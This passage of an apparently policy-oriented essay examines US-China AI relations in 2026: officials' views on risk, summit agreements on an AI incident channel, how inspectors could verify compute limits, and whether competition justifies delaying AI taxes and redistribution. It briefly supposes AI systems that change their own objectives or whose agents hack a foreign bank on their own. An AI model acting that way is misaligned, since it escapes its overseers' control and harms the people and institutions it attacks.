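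As his one exception, Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which comes close to Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the same forum that evidence and market forces should set the speed of development. He wanted to treat AI like civil aviation, which combines strict safety requirements with technical progress. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was less comfortable, and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set.

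Two weeks earlier, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. But its publication makes it harder to claim that the Party regards such fears only as an American trick.

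### What the governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. AI guardrails and the H200 chip were on the agenda at the first meeting, in May, according to The Next Web. The two countries set up a Board of Trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations judged that it covered "non-sensitive goods" and left out AI and advanced chips.

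U.S. and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before the September summit. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls these the countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks, open a communication channel for AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

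An incident channel resembles the hotlines between nuclear powers. If an American company's AI agents hacked a Chinese bank on their own, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not require either country to slow AI development.

The September agreement is well documented because both governments published nearly the same text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI.

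The November agreement is much less clear. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed "to do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
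|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet again by November | An "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Safety rules (November) | "Joint guardrails" | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Military AI (November) | No major military operation without human involvement | No agreement mentioned, but Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

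The two accounts do not contradict each other, and Xi's remark about human control fits what Bessent described. Official summaries of such meetings are also short and selective. But it is hard to hold a government to an agreement that only the other government has announced. The military part has a precedent. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action.

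The November accounts include no limit on how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said American laboratories still had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department's new rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks the two governments may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

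### What could inspectors count?

A limit that binds both countries needs something to count, a way to inspect it and an agreed response to cheating. Chips are the obvious thing to count, because frontier training needs tens of thousands of them and only a few factories can make the best ones. A treaty could limit how many chips a developer uses together, or how many calculations it uses to train one model.

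The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned amount, so exempting smaller clusters matters little. The limit on training is far stricter than anything Amodei proposes. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as much computation as the agreement would allow.

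A fixed limit on compute allows more capable models as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, governments would have to cut the limit to about 35% of its previous level each year to hold abilities steady.

Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they are training, while the developer keeps a log of each run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that every snapshot belonged to a run that the developer had declared. If a share f of the chips had worked on a secret run, and the inspectors examined n of them, their chance of finding at least one would be

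1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a secret training run used 1% of the chips, inspecting a random sample of 300 would catch it 95% of the time. If it used only 0.1%, the same sample would catch it 26% of the time, and inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips to reach 95%. The system would need records that the chips' owner couldn't alter. It would also have to protect the model weights from the inspectors, since each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

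The best argument that verification would fail is that sampling cannot find chips a country has never declared, and the United States does not know how many smuggled chips are already in China. But nobody has yet had a register of chips or a right to inspect Chinese data centres. A treaty could provide both, and inspectors at chip factories could count new chips before they could be hidden.

A large data centre would also be hard to hide. At 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its equipment, 100,000 H100s would use 150 megawatts, and satellites can see the power lines and cooling equipment that such a site needs. Smaller sites could escape notice but would help the cheater less. Avi Parrack of Forethought uses a rule that research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, so a laboratory with a tenth of its usual chips would work at about 32% of its usual speed. In a year of undetected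 cheating, it would make a little under four months of progress at its usual speed. That would be worrying if the American lead were three months, but tolerable if it were eight.

### Lessons from a missile treaty

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Soviet leaders had long treated inspections on their territory as spying, but they agreed to let Americans watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. To reach the same limit of zero, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991 and the United States 846.

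The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one from the outside, so inspectors used X-ray equipment to tell them apart. AI inspectors would have a similar problem, because developers can use the same chips to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Shavit's snapshots would let inspectors tell these uses apart, but engineers would have to make them work on chips that many companies use for private business.

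The treaty also shows how slow a response to cheating can be. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but didn't withdraw until 2019. Five years is far too long for AI, so an agreement would have to set deadlines for answering an accusation and specify what the accuser could do if it got no satisfactory answer. The simplest response would be to resume developing AI at full speed, which the United States could do quickly because it has many more chips than China.

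Arms control has a much worse record where there is little to count. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Some proposed limits on AI look similarly hard to verify. A rule that a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its own research would not change the number of chips, so inspectors would have to know which model the engineers were using. Gao's preferred limit, on systems that can change their own objectives, would require inspectors to examine the models themselves. Nobody outside an army can easily check whether an officer considered a target or just approved what the AI suggested.

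It is possible in principle to verify limits on large training runs, but much harder to verify limits on AI self-improvement or military use. Even for training runs, the verification equipment is not ready for a treaty. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommends that the United States fund verification technology now so that a future president has the option of making an agreement.

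## Does the competition justify putting off redistribution?

Competition with China is a reason to avoid some taxes on AI, such as a tax on computing power, which makes frontier models more expensive to develop. It is a weak reason to put off redistribution in general, because a well-designed tax on profits mostly does not raise that cost, and the government can support displaced workers without any special tax on AI.

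Supporters of delay argue that taxing AI, or giving the public a share in it, would lead investors to spend less on chips and research, drive developers abroad or raise the price of compute. American models would then improve more slowly, and China could take the lead. They conclude that the government should let AI companies keep their gains until the United States has won, and share them out afterwards.

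### Who has made the argument

Far fewer people have used the competition argument against redistribution than against safety rules. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) lists antitrust, privacy and industrial policy, but not taxes or welfare, as the areas where industry and security officials invoked the race.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, called a tax on AI tokens "just a tax on American companies" that would make foreign models more attractive, according to The AI Daily Brief. The investor Mark Cuban had proposed such a tax, and other founders made similar objections, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. The AI newsletter also cites David Friedman, who says a tax on AI providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones, because American businesses would buy from abroad to avoid it.

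The most detailed version is *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, from the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank. In it, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson warn that two Democratic proposals "could drive AI investment overseas". *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, calls token and compute taxes "a tax on innovation" that would harm national competitiveness. However, it is a column for a South Korean newspaper and does not mention China.

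On 31 August 2026 Donald Trump attacked local opposition to data centres, writing that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement". His post was not about taxes, but Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC suspects that it will make Republicans in Congress hesitate to tax AI, according to Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*.

None of these critics says that redistribution should wait until the United States has beaten China. The Tax Foundation prefers a tax system that treats all industries alike, and it thinks existing taxes will capture much of the gains from AI anyway. The argument for delay is therefore partly a reconstruction, based on what the competition argument would imply about taxes.

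### What lawmakers and companies have proposed

In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in construction and care. A company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever was higher. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, these rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and increase as unemployment rose. PolicyRisk reports that the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which would let it respond if the competition with China became critical.

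Senator Ron Wyden wants to tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators, meaning their total sales before costs. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a rate in the low single digits. It would also stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment for new data centres. Senator Mark Warner's bill would end that deduction for AI data centres without adding a new tax. Wyden's staff write that their plan would not endanger American leadership in AI. They give no estimate to support this, but point out that the biggest companies will spend about $700 billion on data centres this year.

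Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, collected in shares instead of money, and put the shares in a public fund. The fund would pay dividends to Americans and spend on housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sam Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, Osmonbekov reports.

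Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which he admitted was not in his economic interest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also proposes wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. OpenAI has suggested that governments may need to raise taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to ITIF.

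| Measure | Example | How it could slow frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on tokens or AI revenue | Casar's bill | Leaves companies less money for compute |
| Tax on data centres | Wyden's and Warner's proposals | Makes new data centres more expensive |
| Tax on profits | A higher corporate tax rate | Very little, if companies can deduct investment at once |
| Public ownership | Sanders's fund | Leads investors to expect a smaller share of the gains |
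| Pledge to share windfall profits | A "windfall clause" in a company's rules | Very little, since the company pays only after exceptional profits |
| Payments from general revenue | Wage insurance, income support | Not directly |

Competition with China is almost no reason to put off payments funded from general revenue. Congress could fund wage insurance with a sales tax or a higher income tax without raising the price of AI developers' chips.

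### How a tax changes the return on a data centre

Suppose a company spends $100 million on equipment that brings in $110 million a year later and is then worthless. Without tax, the company earns 10%. Now suppose profits are taxed at 21%, the current American corporate rate, and the company can deduct the whole cost at once. The deduction saves it $21 million in tax on its other profits, so the equipment costs it $79 million after tax. A year later, it pays tax on the full $110 million and keeps $86.9 million, which is again 10% more than the $79 million it spent.

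The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost and received 21% of the proceeds. If C is the cost, R the proceeds and t the tax rate, the company's return is

((1 − t) × R) / ((1 − t) × C) − 1 = R/C − 1.

The tax rate cancels out, so even a 50% tax would leave the return at 10%.

Economists call this immediate deduction expensing, and a 2025 law made it permanent for most equipment. Quartz reports that servers, networking equipment and cooling equipment qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) explains that expensing reduces the company-level effective tax rate to zero on investments financed by shareholders. The rate is negative on investments financed with debt, because companies can deduct the interest too. Congress could therefore raise the corporate tax rate with little effect on the incentive to buy more chips, as long as it kept expensing.

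Such a tax still raises money, because some investments earn far more than investors need to make them worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, call this extra return a rent. They recommend sparing the normal return and taxing rents heavily, because the investment would go ahead anyway.

Warner's bill does raise the cost of equipment. Suppose the company had to deduct its $100 million in five equal yearly installments, starting immediately. At an interest rate of 10%, the tax saving would be worth $17.5 million instead of $21 million, so the equipment would have to earn about 4% more to break even. A developer with a fixed budget would get about 4% less compute, which would put it about 11 days behind at the recent growth rate of frontier training compute.

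In the Tax Foundation's own forecast, Lautz and colleagues also find little harm, estimating that Warner's bill would shrink the American economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. The bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years but lose money in the last three, because it mostly makes companies pay the same tax sooner. It is therefore a small threat to the American lead, but a poor way to pay for lasting support.

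Casar's tax would take 3% of a company's AI revenue at today's unemployment rate, provided that rate is 5% or less. A company that spent all its revenue on compute and could not raise its prices would buy 3% less compute, which would put it about eight days behind where it would be without the tax. If the tax rate stayed the same, this delay would not grow each year. The starting rates would not give China the lead, though the bill's higher rates and investors' reactions could have larger effects.

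A tax on revenue is harder on companies with thin profit margins. Lautz and colleagues point out that a 4% tax on gross receipts can take 40% of a company's net income, or even 200%. It takes 40% if the company keeps ten cents of each dollar as profit, and 200% if it keeps two cents. A company that is losing money still has to pay. Casar sees this as an advantage, because the tax raises money even if employers lay off workers before AI companies make a profit, but it is a serious drawback for a young developer spending everything it has on growth.

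### Would a token tax send customers to China?

Luckey and Friedman's objection depends on which providers have to pay the tax. If it applies only to American providers, their customers have a reason to buy from foreign ones. If it applies to every sale to an American customer, Chinese providers have to charge it too, just as sales tax applies to imported cars. Korinek and Lockwood recommend charging token taxes on final consumers and exempting business use, so that the tax does not make production more expensive.

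But a business exemption would leave out the use of AI most likely to replace workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers a tax on companies' use of AI because it would make employers think harder before replacing people. It notes that a tax on access to outside models could encourage companies to develop AI internally. Companies could also avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on their own servers, and most of the leading downloadable models are Chinese. So a tax on business use could help Chinese developers even if it treated every seller equally.

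This effect would probably be small at a rate of 2% or 3%. Chinese models are often much cheaper already, so a company that has stayed with an American one is unlikely to leave over a 3% tax. A fixed charge per token would be riskier. Friedman says token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years, so a charge that was small at first could soon exceed the price. Casar's bill avoids this problem by taxing the value of tokens.

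Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, think many proposals to tax AI aim both to reduce its use and to raise a lot of money. These goals conflict because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI raises little money. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively, whichever industry it comes from.

Expensing creates a similar conflict. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but can deduct the cost of machines at once, so the tax system makes it cheaper to automate a job. Bill Gates, quoted by Osmonbekov, complains that it "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Keeping expensing protects investment in AI but also preserves this advantage for machines. Congress could reduce the advantage by cutting payroll taxes, without raising taxes on data centres, but it would need to replace the lost revenue.

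### When a profits tax does discourage investment

The calculation above assumes that the company has other profits to deduct the cost from. A company without profits has to carry the loss forward to a later year. If it first makes a profit five years later, its $21 million tax saving is worth about $13 million today at 10% interest, so the equipment costs it $87 million instead of $79 million. Alphabet can use the whole deduction at once because it has profits from advertising. A higher corporate tax rate would widen this gap between established companies and newcomers. The government could close it by paying the saving in cash or adding interest to the losses, though Korinek and Lockwood say that treating gains and losses equally is difficult in practice.

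A reward for taking risks can also easily look like a windfall. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $150 million. A 50% tax on the winner's gain of $140 million takes $70 million and leaves the investor with $80 million, less than the $100 million invested. If the tax also refunded half the money lost on the other nine, the investor would end up with $125 million. Taxing only the successes would discourage risky investments that were worth making.

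Companies can also move their profits. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that without international cooperation technology companies would use tax havens and owners would move capital abroad. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of tax revenue, but a weaker reason to fear for the American lead, because a company that books its profits in a tax haven can leave its engineers and chips in California. Even if it builds its next data centre in Norway, it is still an American developer, although the foreign site may be harder to protect from theft. Growiec and colleagues also mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales, which would be harder to move than profits.

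*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) suggests that redistribution is harder for countries whose AI belongs to foreigners. In its economic model, as AI does more of the work, foreigners own more of such a country's capital. The United States has an easier task because American companies own the leading AI models.

Investors also care about the taxes they expect, so promising a high tax for later can discourage investment more than charging it now. Suppose Congress keeps the corporate rate at 21% but promises to raise it to 35% once the United States has won. A company that buys the $100 million of equipment just before the change pays $79 million after its deduction at the 21% rate. It then keeps $71.5 million of its $110 million in proceeds after paying the 35% tax, a loss of more than 9%. If the rate had been 35% from the start, the equipment would have cost the company $65 million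 after the deduction, and it would have earned the usual 10%.

### Should the public take shares?

A tax paid in shares, like Sanders's, does not directly take cash that a company could spend on chips, but it could discourage future investors. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, new AI companies would have to hand over half their equity once they became large enough. Someone who invests $100 million hoping to get $300 million back could then expect only $150 million if the company succeeds. Under a profits tax with expensing, the government would have paid half the cost of the investment, but under this tax it would not.

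Korinek and Lockwood see the same problem with any surprise tax on existing wealth. Such a tax does no harm in theory, because people have already made their investments, but a government that imposes one cannot easily convince investors that it won't impose another.

A public fund could avoid the problem by buying shares at the market price. If it bought new shares directly from the developers, it would even give them money for chips. But the government would have to find the money first.

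Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, doubts that AI companies are suitable for such a fund. Sanders cites Norway and Alaska, but Cameron replies that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds. A government that depends on dividends from AI companies may also be less willing to restrain them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public investment partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If so, public ownership could strengthen the competition argument.

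### When would the United States have won?

The argument for delaying redistribution includes no date when the delay would end. Anthropic, which wants a longer American lead, writes that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". A 24-month lead might count as a victory, but it could later shrink, and so could an advantage in chips. Without an agreed test for when the competition is over, opponents of redistribution could say every year that it was still going on.

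Someone who sincerely wants only to delay redistribution could write the condition for starting it into law. A tax could start on a fixed date, for example, or when AI profits pass a certain level. Casar's bill uses unemployment as its condition, and the government already measures that every month, while any measure of the lead over China depends heavily on the choice of tests.

It is unclear whether the owners of AI would be easier or harder to tax later. Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity, and a finished data centre cannot move abroad. But richer owners would have more money to spend on lobbying, and Growiec and colleagues expect them to press for public payments that grow more slowly than their own income from capital. Workers would also have less bargaining power, because employers who no longer need them have little to fear from a strike.

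Waiting makes public ownership more expensive. A fund that buys 5% of a company worth $200 billion pays $10 billion. If the company then grows to $2 trillion, a fund that waited would have to pay $100 billion for the same stake and would have missed the gain. Korinek and Lockwood therefore class wealth funds and windfall clauses as preparations to make before AI displaces many workers.

Putting off redistribution would hurt the people who lose their jobs or have to accept lower wages. Amodei thinks there is a "decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses. If fast AI development protects the whole country from China, as the competition argument holds, displaced workers lose income for a benefit that everyone shares. Countries usually pay for defence out of taxes, which spread the cost beyond one group of workers.

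Support also takes time to organise, so if Congress waited for mass unemployment, it would have to expand weak programmes in a hurry. Kumar told Leddy that the federal government has a long history of running large retraining programmes, "none of it very good". Leddy cites an estimate from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, that the United States spends a fifth as much on employment programmes as other advanced economies do on average.

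### Does sharing the gains help a country compete?

Anthropic's scenario paper calls resilience the fourth front of the competition, alongside better models, domestic adoption and worldwide sales. Resilience here means staying politically stable through the economic changes that AI brings. Klaassen and McDonald argue that workers who distrust AI will resist using it, and that governments need credible, well-funded plans for job losses. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

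The survey does not show that redistribution creates trust. Klaassen and McDonald attribute the Chinese figure largely to decades in which technology visibly improved daily life. Some people in China may also hesitate to criticise something their government promotes.

There is better evidence that public opposition can slow AI down. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Amodei had written in June that hostility to data centres was largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, a government could make data centres more acceptable by sharing the gains from AI.

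The opponents' own reasons were more local: utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. A monthly payment to every American would not reduce a data centre's noise. Lower electricity bills for its neighbours might do more to win them over, and Amodei says Anthropic has already pledged to cover increases in electricity prices.

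Still, a small tax could be worthwhile even if it increased public consent only slightly. If a 3% tax reduced developers' compute by 3% but kept local opposition from blocking a larger share, the United States would have more compute than it would without the tax. Nobody has measured how many votes such a tax would change.

### What China does for displaced workers

Chinese law protects workers from dismissal more strongly than American law does. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employer needs a legal reason to dismiss someone and often owes a month's pay for each year of service. Most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason and owe no severance pay. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man dismissed after his employer used AI to replace his work collecting map data. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company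 had chosen to adopt AI and could not treat that as an unforeseeable change in circumstances.

China is less generous with cash benefits. Its unemployment insurance payments can last up to two years, compared with about six months in most American states, but they are usually below the local minimum wage. Only about a third of Chinese workers have this insurance, and many rural migrants and delivery drivers do not.

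So China offers no model of redistribution. One city's arbitration case is only modest evidence of national policy, but it suggests that Chinese officials are willing to make automation more expensive for employers while the competition continues. If both countries protect their workers, the United States loses less of its lead by doing so than it would if China did nothing.

### Dividing gains that do not yet exist

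A more convincing reason to wait, which has little to do with China, is that there may not be much to redistribute yet. Growiec and colleagues, who favour redistribution, say the economic effects of AI outside narrow uses such as coding have been disappointing so far. Gordon and Patel warn that a tax on windfall profits may not raise significant revenue for years. A government that promised generous payments now might have to borrow the money or tax the industry before the industry had much to share.

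Even slightly slower growth could then be expensive. If, in a hypothetical case, an early tax cut the growth of AI's gains from 30% a year to 28%, the gains would be 14% smaller after ten years, and so would the payments to a public that took a fixed share. A tax that slows growth is therefore much worse than one that only takes a share of each year's gains.

The tax system is also in less immediate danger than some supporters of AI taxes suggest. ITIF calculates that workers' share of national income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue dropped below the previous year's level. Gordon and Patel cite a study by three economists in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario. Even in the best scenario, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to about 126% by 2056, so the government would have no large surplus to hand out.

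These are good reasons not to promise large fixed payments today, but they do not count against Congress passing rules now that would cost companies little until the gains arrived. A windfall clause, for example, takes nothing from a company that never makes exceptional profits. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, and say people should not be able to sell or accumulate these rights. The payments stay small if AI disappoints and grow with its owners' income if it makes them very rich, so nobody has to decide first whether the United States has beaten China.
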